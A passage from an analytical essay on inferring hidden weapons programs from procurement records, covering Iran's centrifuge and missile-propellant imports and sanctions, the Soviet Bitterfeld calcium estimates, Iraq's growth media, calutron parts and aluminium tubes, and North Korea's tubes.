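Iran backed this up with instruction manuals, funding requests and shipping papers, and IAEA inspectors found the balancing machine in the engineering department. In February 2008 the agency reported that the matter was "no longer outstanding at this stage".

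Porter is persuasive on those four items, though a machine that was in a university workshop in 2008 may have been somewhere else in 1991. His account explains the other evidence less well. Teaching students about induction doesn't require enrichment components, and the order numbers on some of Sharif's other requests carried the code of a department in the center that Albright and Brannan associate with centrifuges. The center also bought American whole-body counters, which measure radioactivity inside a person, and told the supplier that they were for Sharif. In another end-user check, in 2004, investigators traced them to the center's own headquarters. This proves less than it seems to, because although Iran lied about the user, the counters fit the center's official purpose of preparing for nuclear accidents.

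Shahmoradi most likely bought some things for the university and others for the center. The telexes date the effort precisely and show how it worked. They are poor evidence of its scale, because a telex may record an enquiry that never led to a delivery, and one balancing machine would suit a laboratory as well as a small pilot plant. The center's listed address was a post-office box at the university.

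### Kalaye Electric

Iran's successful centrifuge work took place elsewhere, under its civilian Atomic Energy Organization. Iran said the organization tested its first centrifuges at the Tehran Nuclear Research Center and moved the work in 1995 to the workshop of a company called Kalaye Electric (Arms Control Wonk, 2014). Iran admitted that it had struggled to make the components itself.

Western governments had been watching Iran's nuclear purchases since at least the early 1990s and had a good idea of their purpose. But the secret activities became public only in mid-2002, when an Iranian opposition group revealed them, according to *Iran's Nuclear Program*, Albright's 2007 testimony to Congress. IAEA inspectors took samples at the Kalaye company in August 2003, after Iran had renovated the building. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas. The UN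 Security Council did not sanction the company until December 2006.

It isn't surprising that purchases failed to reveal Kalaye. A foreign supplier's records stop at the address on the order or at an Iranian port, and the last truck journey is documented only in Iran. A test workshop also needs few parts compared with a full plant, so there would have been fewer shipments to follow. Procurement records may have helped the opposition group or its sources, but the public record doesn't show that they contributed to the discovery.

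The Congressional Research Service judged in *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2012) that the IAEA would almost certainly notice if Iran made bomb material at its declared plants, and that Iran would therefore probably use covert ones. Evidence that Iran had bought centrifuge parts would give inspectors reason to look for a covert plant, but it would not show them the location, which is a serious limitation.

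### Missile propellant from China

Iran's missile program is a more recent case and involves far larger quantities. Solid-fuelled missiles burn their fuel with oxygen from ammonium perchlorate, which factories can make from sodium perchlorate. A missile expert quoted by gCaptain says Iran has bought sodium perchlorate from China since at least the mid-2000s.

On 22 January 2025, the Financial Times reported that two Iranian ships, the Golbon and the Jairan, were carrying 1,000 tons of sodium perchlorate. According to Western security officials cited in Iran International's *Iran ships in key missile ingredient from China* (2025), the cargo would yield 960 tons of ammonium perchlorate, which would make 1,300 tons of propellant, enough for 260 medium-range missiles. The first figure follows from molecular weights, since a molecule of ammonium perchlorate weighs 96 percent as much as a molecule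 of sodium perchlorate. The other figures assume that the propellant is about 74 percent ammonium perchlorate and that each missile holds five tons of propellant.

The Golbon reached Bandar Abbas, Iran's main port, on 13 February with most of the cargo, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, February 14, 2025* (2025). Newspapers had named the ship three weeks earlier. More followed, and Bell and Mezzofiore, in *Western intelligence says Iran is rearming despite UN sanctions, with China's help*, followed several of the later voyages for CNN with ship-tracking data and the crews' own social media posts. Set beside the official responses, the year went like this:

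| Date in 2025 | Shipments | Official action |
|---|---|---|
| January–February | About 1,000 tons | |
| 29 April | | The United States designates six firms and six people |
| 22 May to mid-June | Another 1,000 tons, on the Hamouna | |
| 27 September | | UN sanctions on Iran return |
| From 29 September | 2,000 tons in 10 to 12 shipments | |
| 12 November | | The United States designates the MVM partnership |

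Iran Watch's *New Sanctions Targeting Iran's Ballistic Missile Program* (2025) records that the April designations covered the purchase and shipping of the propellant ingredients. GovCon Exec names an Iranian trading company as the buyer and a logistics firm in Shenzhen as the shipper. Less than a month later, the Hamouna left China with the next 1,000 tons. Two of the firms behind the autumn shipments had been under American sanctions since April. Others were little more than false telephone numbers and billing addresses, according to CNN's European sources.

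These purchases were good evidence of purpose, because an organisation that buys thousands of tons of sodium perchlorate and other propellant ingredients for a military customer is almost certainly making rocket fuel. The timing was also good evidence, because the largest deliveries came after Iran's 12-day war with Israel in June, when it had missiles to replace. At least two of the autumn ships had left China before the UN sanctions returned, so Iran had ordered their cargoes under the old rules.

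The evidence on scale is weaker, although it looks precise. CNN's sources supplied the tonnage, and an expert told CNN that 2,000 tons would fuel about 500 missiles. That is four tons of sodium perchlorate per missile, close to the 3.85 tons implied in January, so both estimates may rest on the same assumptions. At four tons each, the year's 4,000 tons would fuel roughly 1,000 missiles. But some of the chemical may never have reached a factory, since investigators believe sodium perchlorate caused the April explosion at Bandar Abbas that killed 70 people. Five hundred missiles would also be only two and a half months of output at the 200 a month that Iran had reportedly planned before the war.

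These enforcement cases did not reveal the location of the plants where Iran mixed the propellant and filled the missiles. Parchin, the customer in the MVM case, handled imports and exports, so its name on an order doesn't establish where the material went next.

Enforcement also ran into a legal gap, because the UN bans ammonium perchlorate by name but does not list sodium perchlorate. The restored resolutions prohibit supplying anything that could contribute to a nuclear weapons delivery system, and a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment told CNN that this should cover sodium perchlorate. China could dispute that reading, and it also rejects the return of the sanctions.

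### The 2015 deal's procurement channel

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. For almost ten years, sales to Iran of nuclear goods and listed dual-use goods needed approval through a procurement channel under the UN Security Council. This gave outsiders a legal route to compare with Iran's illegal purchases. A listed item that turned up in Iran without approval was a violation, whatever the buyer said it was for.

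Iran's procurement channel received few requests. *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 2)* (DeLozier and Henderson, 2018) counts 37 between the channel's start in 2016 and June 2018, or little more than one a month. Most came from Germany and concerned goods for ordinary industries such as cars, oil and medicine. Only one or two involved Iran's declared nuclear program. Britain blocked a request for Kazakhstan to sell Iran 950 tons of uranium ore concentrate over three years.

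DeLozier and Henderson find the number of requests suspiciously low, because routine maintenance alone should have required more parts. They acknowledge that some materials for two of Iran's nuclear sites were exempt, and that Iran could legally buy items just below the technical thresholds. Many foreign companies also avoided Iran even after the deal because they feared the remaining American sanctions. That would have reduced the number of requests without any smuggling, so a low count is weak evidence by itself.

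The shipments that bypassed the channel are stronger evidence. The United Arab Emirates told the UN in April 2018 that it had seized four such shipments in 2016 and 2017, including tungsten, which can be used in nuclear weapons and missiles. A week later the United States reported deliveries of an aluminium alloy and of carbon fibre, which Iran had used in advanced centrifuges when it couldn't get maraging steel. The UN's report on these cases didn't name the supplying countries. DeLozier and Henderson blame a flaw in the channel's design, which made the supplier responsible for seeking approval and so let Iran claim ignorance when a shipment was discovered.

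The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions that November, which gave companies even less reason to apply. The channel formally ended on 27 September 2025, when Britain, France and Germany brought back the earlier UN sanctions through the deal's "snapback" clause. Iran, China and Russia dispute that this was lawful, but they hold that the UN resolution behind the channel expired three weeks later anyway. A ban has replaced the system of permissions, so analysts no longer have a list of approved purchases to compare others with. China, the most important supplier for missile propellant, doesn't appear to consider itself bound by the ban.

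### Operation Economic Outcast

American designations multiplied after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, but supplies from China continued. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Iran Fact Sheet* (2026) cites reports that two state-owned Iranian ships loaded sodium perchlorate in a Chinese port after the American strikes began.

In August the United States started a sanctions campaign called Operation Economic Outcast. On the 24th the Treasury designated nearly 60 people, companies and ships, and the State Department added more, according to Mr. Sanctions' *State Department Press Release and Fact Sheet* (2026). The targets included a ring that supplied Iran's military and missile programs, as well as hackers and oil shippers. A second round on 29 September focused more narrowly on weapons purchases. *US imposes sanctions on 13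 tied to Iran weapons procurement* (Shalal, 2026) lists a representative of Iran's defence ministry in Beijing who had arranged purchases of finished weapons and dual-use components. The same round targeted an Iranian electronics buyer that supplied both the state's military aircraft company and the organisation that runs its solid-fuelled missile program, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 Targets Over Iran Weapons Procurement Under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026).

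The campaign then moved from buyers to their funding. In October it targeted Iran's remaining tankers, and in November the "oil trustees" who sell Iran's oil abroad (U.S. Treasury, *Operation Economic Outcast Targets Corrupt Regime Insiders Exploiting Iran's Oil Sector*). On 23 November the Treasury designated more than two dozen exchange houses, front companies and officials. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions Two Dozen Iranian Exchange Houses and Front Companies* (2026) reports that, in the Treasury's view, Iranian banks own affiliates called rahbar companies, which manage sanctions evasion for the banks' clients. The department thinks these affiliates and the exchange houses pay and collect money through thousands of front companies, mostly in Dubai and Hong Kong.

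This is more detail than earlier rounds gave about who moves Iran's money. If there are thousands of fronts, a round of two dozen designations reaches at most about one percent of them, and replacing one costs little more than a registration fee. When the Treasury listed six Chinese and Hong Kong companies in February 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Iran kept trying to buy through new front companies, according to *U.S. Sanctions Iranian Drone Procurement Network* (USIP Iran Primer, 2025).

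### The purchases nobody published

Every case so far is known because someone noticed it. A study of caught smugglers can prove that a method exists and give a minimum for the quantities involved, but it can't measure the share of smuggling that enforcement catches, because it doesn't count the purchases that got through. It will also overstate the importance of methods that fail.

Estimating the share of front companies that governments have found requires a second list that doesn't come from enforcement. Biologists count fish the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose that governments have designated 100 front companies, and that an independent leak contains the names of 200, of which 20 are on the governments' list. Then the governments have found about a tenth of the firms, and there are about 1,000 in all.

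In *Iran's hidden web of military agencies*, published by Reuters in October 2026, Finch, Michael and colleagues used Iranian bank, government and import records to identify more than 5,000 numbered agencies. All have names beginning "MOD" and share the defence ministry's address in Tehran. Their official founding date is 11 February 1979, but most date from 2013. Since January 2025 the network had imported at least $2 billion worth of hardware, explosives and heavy trucks. Reuters could find no evidence that any Western government had designated any of the agencies.

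The two lists therefore have no overlap, but they contain different kinds of entities. The numbered agencies appear to be arms of the ministry, which the United States designated in 2007. Listing each number would add little to the legal ban, although it would help banks that screen payments by name. Western governments mostly designate the foreign firms that buy for Iran, and estimating the share they catch would require comparing the designated firms with the foreign firms in the Reuters records. Intelligence services may also have known about the agencies without disclosing them. The lack of overlap therefore doesn't measure how much of Iran's buying network governments detected. The discovery does show that a very large buying system operated for over a decade without appearing on the public lists, and that anyone who studied Iran only through designations would have missed it.

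The size of the system is also uncertain. EconoTimes' *Reuters Links Iran Defense-Linked Agency to $2.3 Billion in Hardware Imports* (2026) notes that Reuters credited a single agency with $2.3 billion and the whole network with at least $2 billion. Both figures can be true because the second is a minimum, but the total could then be far higher. Reuters checked only part of some 19,000 import records against other evidence and relied partly on a website of leaked documents whose operators it couldn't identify. Separate reporting from Iranian customs data makes a large flow more believable. The Wall Street Journal counted about 1,300 air shipments of drone and missile components from China to the ministry in the first half of 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *China sent Iran 1,300 shipments of drone, missile components this year*.

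In 97 percent of the shipments in the same records, which Reuters reviewed, the parties settled "without currency transfer". Trusted middlemen abroad hold the proceeds of Iranian oil sales in foreign banks, buy the goods there and ship them to Iran, so no payment leaves the country. A bank's question about a late payment exposed the Physics Research Center in 1991, but when a middleman buys the goods, the supplier's bank sees only a local customer paying with local money. Published cases therefore probably over-represent buyers who still pay across borders, order from companies in countries that enforce controls, or make mistakes. Esau describes one such buyer, Andrey Shevlyakov, who ordered from an American distributor in his own name while on a government blacklist.

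Politics also affects the sample. Washington launched Operation Economic Outcast to isolate Iran and push it towards negotiations, so the surge in designations in late 2026 is weak evidence that Iran was buying more.

Known cases make enforcement against front companies look faster than it is, because they exclude networks that nobody has caught. The MVM partnership made purchases for about two years before OFAC designated it, and Kala Naft's name had been in use for about ten years before Britain and Japan acted.

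### Intelligence services or customs offices

DeLozier and Henderson conclude that intelligence services are better suited to this work than customs offices. Customs officers have to stop illegal shipments and punish the people behind them, while intelligence officers would rather watch, because they can tell from the pattern of purchases how far a program has got. Stopping a shipment warns the buyer, who may set up a new route that takes years to find. Heavy enforcement in Europe and America can also drive the buying to China or Russia, where Western services see less of it. DeLozier and Henderson also argue that interdiction has a poor record, since it only delayed Pakistan's program.

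They suspect that the Emirates were watching in this way, because the report to the UN came almost two years after the first seizure of tungsten and other goods. The example is less helpful than it looks, because a buyer whose goods never arrive already knows that something has gone wrong. The silence could have protected only the authorities' method of finding the shipment.

Intelligence services had the telexes from the Iranian cases for over a decade, and if Porter is right about even some of the items, they misread them. To check the story, inspectors had to visit a university workshop and look for one particular machine. Intelligence services also depend on the records that customs offices, suppliers and banks keep, because no one can follow a network through its directors and payments without them. A government that wants to act openly needs evidence it can publish.

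Intelligence officials knew the names, cargo and destination of the ships carrying the propellant chemical before the Golbon arrived, and the press published all three. The chemical reached Iran anyway. Neither better intelligence nor better customs work in Europe would have stopped it, because only China could have kept the ships in port. When the exporting country won't act, outsiders may only be able to monitor shipments unless they use force.

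Where a customs office can act, the value of delay depends on the program's goal. DeLozier and Henderson treat delay as a disappointing substitute for prevention, which is reasonable for a state that wants one nuclear weapon, because losing a year means it still gets the weapon a year later. An early seizure would be worth much more against a machine industry that doubles annually, because losing a year would leave it half as large at every later date as it would otherwise have been.

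## Can a hidden program be measured from its purchases?

Sometimes, but only when outsiders can count nearly all of an input that has few other uses. The estimate that Iran's 4,000 tons of sodium perchlorate would fuel about 1,000 missiles is a simple material balance, an estimate of hidden output made by comparing the inputs acquired with the known legitimate uses. As a formula:

hidden output ≤ (inputs acquired − legitimate use) ÷ input needed per unit of output

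Analysts of the Iranian shipments assumed that none of the chemical had a legitimate use. Their estimate of the number of missiles is an upper limit, because Iran may have stored or lost some of the chemical. Iran could have made more missiles only if it had another source or needed less of the chemical for each one than they assumed.

To trust the ceiling, an analyst has to know:

- how much of the input the program got from every source, including home production and old stocks, because a missed supplier makes the ceiling too low;
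- how much ordinary users consume, and how much is still sitting in warehouses;
- the least input the program could manage with per unit, because an unexpectedly efficient process gets more output from the same purchases;
- which process the program uses, and whether it could switch to a different input.

Subtracting civilian use from total acquisitions gives an imprecise estimate of the excess when civilian use makes up most of the total. Suppose a country acquires 1,000 tons of a metal, its civilian industry uses 900, and each figure could be wrong by 5 percent. The estimated excess is 100 tons, but the true amount could be anywhere from 5 to 195. If civilian industry uses only 10 tons, the estimated excess is 990 tons, and the same percentage errors could change it by only about 5 percent.

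### Calcium from Bitterfeld

In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported in Berlin that a plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. In *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, Lowenhaupt describes how he and his colleagues in American atomic intelligence used this tip to estimate Soviet uranium production. They already knew that a German company, Auer, had used calcium during the war to turn uranium oxide into the metal that reactors need, and that Auer's research team was now working for the Soviets.

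By mid-January 1947 other sources had confirmed the work and put the Soviet requirement at 30 tons a month. The analysts then asked who else might want that much. During the war Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons a month for radio tube manufacturers and about 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings. American customers outside the atomic program bought only 3 to 5 tons a year.

Those ordinary uses would have made 30 tons a month of common calcium hard to interpret. But the Soviets wanted calcium so pure that Bitterfeld had to distil it. No German industry had needed that purity, so the calcium had almost no legitimate use. Frank Spedding, an expert on uranium metal at the Ames Laboratory in Iowa, explained that the calcium must contain almost no boron or a few other elements, because traces of them absorb neutrons and can stop a reactor.

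The analysts also needed to know where the calcium went. A source with access to the company's records provided evidence that three rail cars of it had left on 26 July 1947 for Elektrostal, a steel town east of Moscow. An earlier British report described three carloads of uranium ore going to the same town. A British agent at Bitterfeld later supplied monthly shipment figures, box by box. The American company Union Carbide used its experience of making calcium to judge how efficiently the Soviets could use it.

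By mid-1949 the analysts had counted a stockpile of 680 tons of distilled calcium, which they thought could easily have made 1,500 tons of uranium metal. Their estimate implies 0.45 tons of calcium per ton of uranium, about a third more than the chemical minimum of 0.34. With no waste, the stockpile could have made about 2,000 tons of uranium.

The analysts also estimated a ceiling from uranium ore, judging that the Soviets probably had enough for 850 tons of metal and possibly enough for 1,320. Calcium and ore were both essential, so the scarcer one would limit output. It was therefore logical to prefer the lower ceiling, and the 1949 estimate assumed a single 250-megawatt reactor. But the analysts had only estimated how much ore the Soviets could find and mine, whereas agents had counted the boxes of calcium. Lowenhaupt blames hubris for the analysts' failure to consider that the Soviets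 knew what they were doing and that the ore estimate was too low.

The calcium was the better guide to the long term. In 1947 it had suggested two reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts, which the analysts thought the Soviets lacked the ore to run. The first Soviet production reactor had a power of 100 megawatts, but by the mid-1950s the total had reached perhaps 700 to 800. Engineers at Bitterfeld had also drawn up plans for a Soviet plant to make the raw material for calcium, "with the possibility of being doubled", but nobody in 1949 saw that as a clue to how far the program would grow.

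The analysts were less successful with dates. They gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible time for a Soviet bomb test and mid-1953 as more likely, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. A stockpile of calcium does not show when a reactor started. The analysts thought the first experimental reactor had started in mid- to late 1947, but it had started on Christmas Day 1946. Bitterfeld's papers contained a hint of the earlier start. In February 1947 the Soviets replaced a purity specification they had worked out from theory with a more realistic one, because they now had a working reactor to learn from. The analysts noticed the change but attributed it to a smaller experiment.

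The count was also becoming less complete. Bitterfeld stopped distilling calcium for about a year from mid-1948, and the analysts inferred, probably correctly, that a plant inside the Soviet Union had taken over. They also worried that the Soviets would switch to magnesium, which the Americans used because it was cheaper, and that the calcium figures would then be useless. They spent a lot of effort on this possibility, but it proved unfounded.

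### Auer's thorium

Auer had misled Western intelligence once before. In the autumn of 1944 the Alsos mission, an Allied team investigating German atomic research, learned that Auer had taken over a French company, Terres-Rares, and shipped its large stock of thorium to Germany. A reactor can convert thorium into a form of uranium usable in bombs. ORAU's *Alsos and the Nazi Thorium* explains that Germany's apparent interest in the metal suggested its research was further ahead than the Allies had thought. The timing also looked suspicious. According to Atlas Obscura's *Raw thorium. Good for your teeth or fuel for Hitler's bombs?*, the French firm had a monopoly on thorium, and its whole supply left Paris just before the city's liberation.

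Auer wanted the thorium for toothpaste. The company had sold a slightly radioactive brand since the 1920s and hoped for a bigger market after the war. Its advertising promised that radiation would strengthen teeth and gums, according to Physics Today's *Radioactive toothpaste and reversed helicity*. Auer also made lantern mantles, another established use for thorium.

Alsos had good reason to suspect Auer, which was making uranium for the German atomic project. But the team knew only how much thorium the company had acquired. It had no figure for how much an ordinary thorium business would use or might want to store, so it couldn't estimate how much of Auer's supply exceeded those needs. Germany also had no working reactor in which to convert the thorium, though Alsos couldn't be sure of that in 1944. The innocent explanation, toothpaste, was unusual enough that an analyst listing sensible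 uses for a trainload of thorium might have missed it.

### Growth medium for Iraq's hospitals

Bacteria multiply in a nutrient mixture called a growth medium. Hospitals use small quantities to identify infections, while a biological weapons plant needs tons. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq told the UN Special Commission, which was inspecting its weapons programs, that ten people had done some basic military research on bacteria and made no weapons. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, the commission tried in autumn 1994 to draw up a material balance of the equipment and growth media Iraq had acquired.

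That April, the United Nations (1995) reported that an Iraqi government import office had bought nearly 39,000 kilograms of medium in 1988, while Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for four to five years, so the hospitals could have used at most about 1,000 kilograms before the guarantee ran out. Even if Iraq had understated their needs tenfold, about 29,000 kilograms would have been left over.

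Iraq said the purchase was a one-off mistake. The inspectors could test this story because they had the shipping quantities and could look at the goods. Laboratories normally buy growth medium in packages of up to a kilogram, since it spoils quickly once opened, but Iraq's had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The import office had bought only a few types, which suited the production of anthrax and botulinum toxin and did not include the ones hospitals used most. The health ministry had also kept buying its usual small packages. It ordered kilograms of two types only months after the import office had bought more than two tons of the same ones.

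The inspectors found about 22 tons still in storage, which left 17 tons missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing drums to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed both the drums and the paperwork after the war. It said none had gone to regions that escaped the riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq had not sent the damaged hospitals any of the good medium it still had. It also admitted that documents it had presented as proof of the deliveries were recreations.

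The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) describes how Iraq acknowledged on 1 July 1995 that it had run an offensive program and produced biological agents. Iraq did so partly because of the missing growth medium and partly because it hoped that disclosure would help to end sanctions. It still denied putting the agents into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, who had directed Iraq's weapons programs, defected to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. The material balance had given inspectors strong grounds to reject Iraq's claim that the medium was for hospitals, but it could not have shown them that Iraq had filled warheads.

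It was not a good measure of output either. The inspectors suspected that Iraq had adjusted its July figures for production and consumption until they accounted for the missing medium. A cheat who knows what the inspectors have counted can do this with any input. The commission later told the Security Council that Iraq had imported enough yeast extract to make three to four times as much anthrax as it declared. In 1999 the commission told the Council that it could not present a biological material balance because there was "no firm basis for either side" (United Nations, 1999).

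Iraq also lied about the weapons it had disposed of. It claimed to have destroyed 89 long-range missiles when it had destroyed 83, to hide that it was building missile engines itself. It had also declared its biological bombs as chemical ones, so when it admitted their real contents, the inspectors had to discard their balance for chemical munitions too.

### The separators nobody counted

Before the 1991 war, foreign governments had missed a much larger set of purchases, which Iraq made to enrich uranium by electromagnetic separation. This method sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter isotope more sharply, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. The United States had used it in the 1940s, but according to *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, American analysts discounted it in Iraq because they considered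 it slow and inefficient.

Davis and Kay, who had both served as inspectors in Iraq, call this "a major prewar intelligence error" in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*. They estimate that the main plant, at Tarmiya, could have produced 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year at its design performance, enough for one or two bombs. When the war began, only 8 of the planned 70 first-stage separators were running, and they were still well short of that performance. The inspectors began to understand the project in mid-1991, with the help of an Iraqi electrical engineer who had fled the country.

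Iraq chose electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) partly because it could make much of the equipment itself and buy the rest without export licences. *EMIS Procurement*, from Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, describes how Iraq disguised the purchases it did make. An Iraqi state electrical company ordered six large iron pieces from a European foundry. At about the same time, another European company ordered 28 pieces from the same foundry, six of them with specifications identical to those in the Iraqi order. All the pieces were for Iraq's magnets. Iraq also spread its orders for about 40 high-voltage power supplies among seven foreign manufacturers, then copied some of them so that it wouldn't have to order hundreds more.

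Those choices mean that different inputs would have given very different impressions of the same plant:

| Input | Imported for Tarmiya | Needed at Tarmiya | Share imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow copper conductor | about 540 tonnes | about 600 tonnes | 90% |
| Soft iron for magnets | 3,600 tonnes | about 10,000 tonnes | 36% |
| High-voltage power supplies | about 40 | almost 1,500 | 3% |

Iraq planned 90 separators there, including 20 smaller ones for the final stage. An analyst who knew the design would have estimated close to 90 from the copper purchases, about 32 from the iron, and two or three from the power supplies. Copper was the best measure because Iraq had not learnt to make the conductor. Purchases would also undercount a machine industry that made most of its own parts.

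Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities should have made anyone suspicious at the time. The copper offered the best chance to notice, because it was so specialised that the Iraqis themselves worried about the orders, but the Finnish supplier apparently never became suspicious. Iron and copper are also used in ordinary electrical equipment, which Iraq had plenty of legitimate reasons to buy. To calculate an excess, someone would first have had to think of magnets for enriching uranium as a possible use.

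The physicist Gsponer (2001) writes in *Iraq's calutrons* that he worked out in 1979 that Iraq intended to enrich uranium with calutrons. But he did not write a report on this until 1995, and Iraq says it chose the method after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. His claim is therefore weak evidence that the later purchases were recognisable.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In November 1990, American agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They later discovered how much they had missed. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, from a presidential inquiry into the intelligence on Iraq, that discovery influenced analysts for years. By 2002, some feared another such surprise.

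They had also found what looked like the evidence, a 2000 order by Iraq's military industry for 60,000 tubes of a strong aluminium alloy, each 900 millimetres long and 81 across. *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003) traces the order from a trader in Baghdad to a company in Jordan, then to an Australian dealer and a factory in China. When the dealer asked about the end use, the head of the Jordanian company, Bashir Ibrahim, said the tubes were for car parts in Canada. A letter from a Canadian firm supported his account, but when Albright later telephoned Bob Abraham, who had signed it, he found that Abraham was Ibrahim.

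In 2001, Jordan seized the first 2,000 or so of the tubes Iraq had ordered. The CIA concluded that they were rotors for centrifuges, and some of its officials took the size of the order as a sign that Iraq was planning thousands or even tens of thousands of machines. The buyers used middlemen and lies, but Iraq would have done the same to buy parts for an ordinary weapon, because UN rules barred it from importing such tubes outside the monitored system for any purpose.

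Iraq was in fact buying parts for artillery rockets. In 1996 it had told inspectors about a rocket, the Nasser 81, whose tubes matched the new order exactly in alloy, diameter and wall thickness. Inspectors had counted more than 66,000 of them that year. The rockets could therefore have used the whole order, leaving no tubes for centrifuges.

The CIA's reading also implied a strangely large number of centrifuges. Analysts at the Department of Energy, which employs the American government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were too narrow and too thick-walled to make good rotors. With rotors this poor, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. According to the WMD Commission, Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, which could have made enough uranium for eight to ten bombs a year. No country trying to get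 a first bomb had ever run so many. A result like that is a reason to check whether the purchased goods have another use.

The information needed for the check was easy to get. The army's rocket specialists told the CIA that the tubes were poor choices for rockets, but they did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that the Nasser 81 was copied from, and the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. Analysts also took the price of up to $17.50 per tube as a sign of unusual importance, although an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a less exacting version.

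Analysts can also look for the other things a program would have to buy. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq's Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented* reports that, according to Energy Department experts, so many centrifuges would have needed hundreds of thousands of other specific components, which nobody had seen Iraq trying to get. The CIA pointed to inquiries about magnets, balancing machines and machine tools. Those items have many uses, and the inquiries helped mislead even the Energy Department, which rejected the tubes as evidence but still believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program.

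UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and could inspect the rocket factories. The Washington Post (2003) reported that by 24 January 2003 they were increasingly confident that the tubes had nothing to do with enrichment. The United States and its allies invaded two months later anyway. American investigators then found no sign of a centrifuge that would have used the tubes. They did find some oddities, such as Iraq demanding very precise tubes from abroad while accepting worse ones from its own factories, which they attributed mostly to bureaucracy and engineers' fear of their superiors. They also learned that Iraq already owned 500 tons of wider aluminium shafts, which would have suited centrifuges better.

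### North Korea's tubes

In 2002 North Korea obtained roughly 150 tons of aluminium tubes from Russia. It also arranged to buy about 200 tons through a German company, Optronic, but in April 2003 authorities stopped a ship in Egypt carrying the first 22 tons. The tubes' dimensions matched the outer casing of a centrifuge built to the Urenco design that Khan had copied. If each casing took about 40 kilograms, as in the Libyan order, the Russian tubes would have been enough for some 3,700 centrifuges.

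The CIA told Congress in November 2002 that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. This inference had better support than the Iraqi one, because North Korea already had centrifuges from Khan and was seeking other enrichment equipment. But the tubes it ordered were for casings, which are among the easier centrifuge parts to make, and they were no evidence that North Korea had rotors to put in them. Albright argued in 2007 that American officials had once again inferred a large plant from an order for tubes. In February of that year, an American intelligence official told the Senate that the agencies had only medium confidence that the program still existed.

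North Korea denied having a uranium enrichment program. Late in 2007 it showed American officials some of the tubes at a factory for conventional weapons and gave them samples. This looked like a repeat of Iraq until American scientists found traces of enriched uranium on the samples. The traces did not settle the matter, because they might have come from contact with equipment from Pakistan.

In November 2010 North Korean officials took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, to a new enrichment hall at Yongbyon, their main nuclear site. They told him it held 2,000 centrifuges and that they had begun building it in April 2009. Hecker doubted they could have built it so quickly without earlier work elsewhere.

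The people who had inferred an enrichment program from the tubes were therefore right about its purpose. Their estimate of its size is harder to judge. The hall was smaller than the Russian tubes would have allowed, but North Korea may have had another plant, used some of the metal for conventional weapons, or bought casings elsewhere. The CIA's date is unconfirmed because nobody has publicly identified a large plant that was running by mid-decade. International inspectors could not trace the tubes because North Korea had expelled them in April 2009.

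### Specific inputs, substitutes and inspectors

A very specific purchase can still suggest the wrong program. Iraq's tubes fitted a known rocket exactly and a centrifuge badly, but the CIA mostly asked whether they could work in a centrifuge. It would have done better to ask how much more likely Iraq was to order those exact tubes for a rocket than for a centrifuge. The specification often matters more than the material. Calcium and growth medium were ordinary purchases until the buyer asked for the calcium to be distilled or the medium to come in 100-kilogram drums. A careful buyer can avoid such clues, as Iraq did when it settled for the second-best grade of graphite for its separators so that it wouldn't need export permits.

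Substitute sources of an input make an estimate based on it less reliable. The calcium count was accurate while Bitterfeld supplied almost all the distilled calcium, and became less so once the Soviets had their own plant. An analyst can guard against this by calculating separate balances for several inputs, as Lowenhaupt's colleagues did with calcium and ore. When the estimates differ, the lowest is the right upper limit only if the analyst has counted the program's whole supply of that input. Otherwise, the difference may mean that the program has a source nobody has found.

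Inspectors can establish what a purchase was for even when the quantity remains uncertain. Access to hospital records, warehouses and factories let them reject one cover story in 1995 and confirm another explanation in 2003. Few governments would allow such access unless they had lost a war. An agent inside the Bitterfeld plant played a similar role, but that took luck and a workforce with reasons to talk.

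A machine industry would be harder to measure because it would buy many things that ordinary factories also buy, such as motors, bearings and machine tools. The best input to count would be one that the industry could not yet make and few others wanted. Looking for unexplained excesses in thousands of products at once would produce many false alarms. The amount the industry bought per ton of new machines would also fall as it learnt to make more of its own parts, so an analyst who used last year's figure would underestimate its growth.

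Errors that are tolerable for a weapons program would also matter more for an industry that grows quickly. The calcium and ore estimates differed by a factor of about 1.8, or a little less than one doubling. The yeast extract was enough to make three to four times the anthrax that Iraq declared, or up to two doublings. If a machine industry doubled every year and a material balance had errors that large, an estimate of when the industry reached a given size could be wrong by one to two years.

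## What can trade statistics and shipping records show?

Few analysts have a source inside a supplier's plant who can report what a program buys, so they usually rely on what traders declare to customs. *Understanding nuclear trade*, by Versino, Cojazzi and Contini, describes how outsiders can get this information. Private companies sell records of individual shipments for a limited set of countries, while trade statistics cover about 150 countries and are often free.

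### Six-digit codes

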